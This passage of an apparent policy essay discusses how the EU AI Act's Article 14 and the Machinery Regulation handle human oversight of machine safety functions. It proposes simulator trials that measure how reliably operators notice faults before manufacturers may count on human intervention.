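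Defenders of the law can reply that it does not rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 obliges the provider to make effective oversight possible, so a system that nobody can oversee does not comply. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer first to remove hazards by design, then to add protective devices, and only then to warn users about the remaining risks and tell them whether they need training. An emergency stop must be a backup to other protection, not a replacement for it. The agencies also ask for automatic failsafes. For the press, a camera must therefore stop the machine in time whether or not anyone is watching.

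This answers the criticism that the law relies on operators' attention for safety, but not the complaint about evidence. A notified body examines a product before sale, so it cannot know how the buyer's operators will behave after several years without an incident. Employers know their crews, but no rule described here requires them to test those crews with hidden faults. Trade unions have good reason to want notified bodies to check learned safety functions, but such a check would be more informative if it included a trial with ordinary operators.

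When the Commission writes the AI requirements for machinery, it could require any manufacturer that counts on human intervention to report how many operators in a realistic simulator trial noticed each important fault, how long they took and how often they intervened unnecessarily. If too few noticed in time, the manufacturer would have to add an automatic safeguard. Trials cost money, and because they cannot reproduce years of routine, their results would be an upper limit on what to expect from a tired operator. Buyers could later use the same simulator for regular practice.
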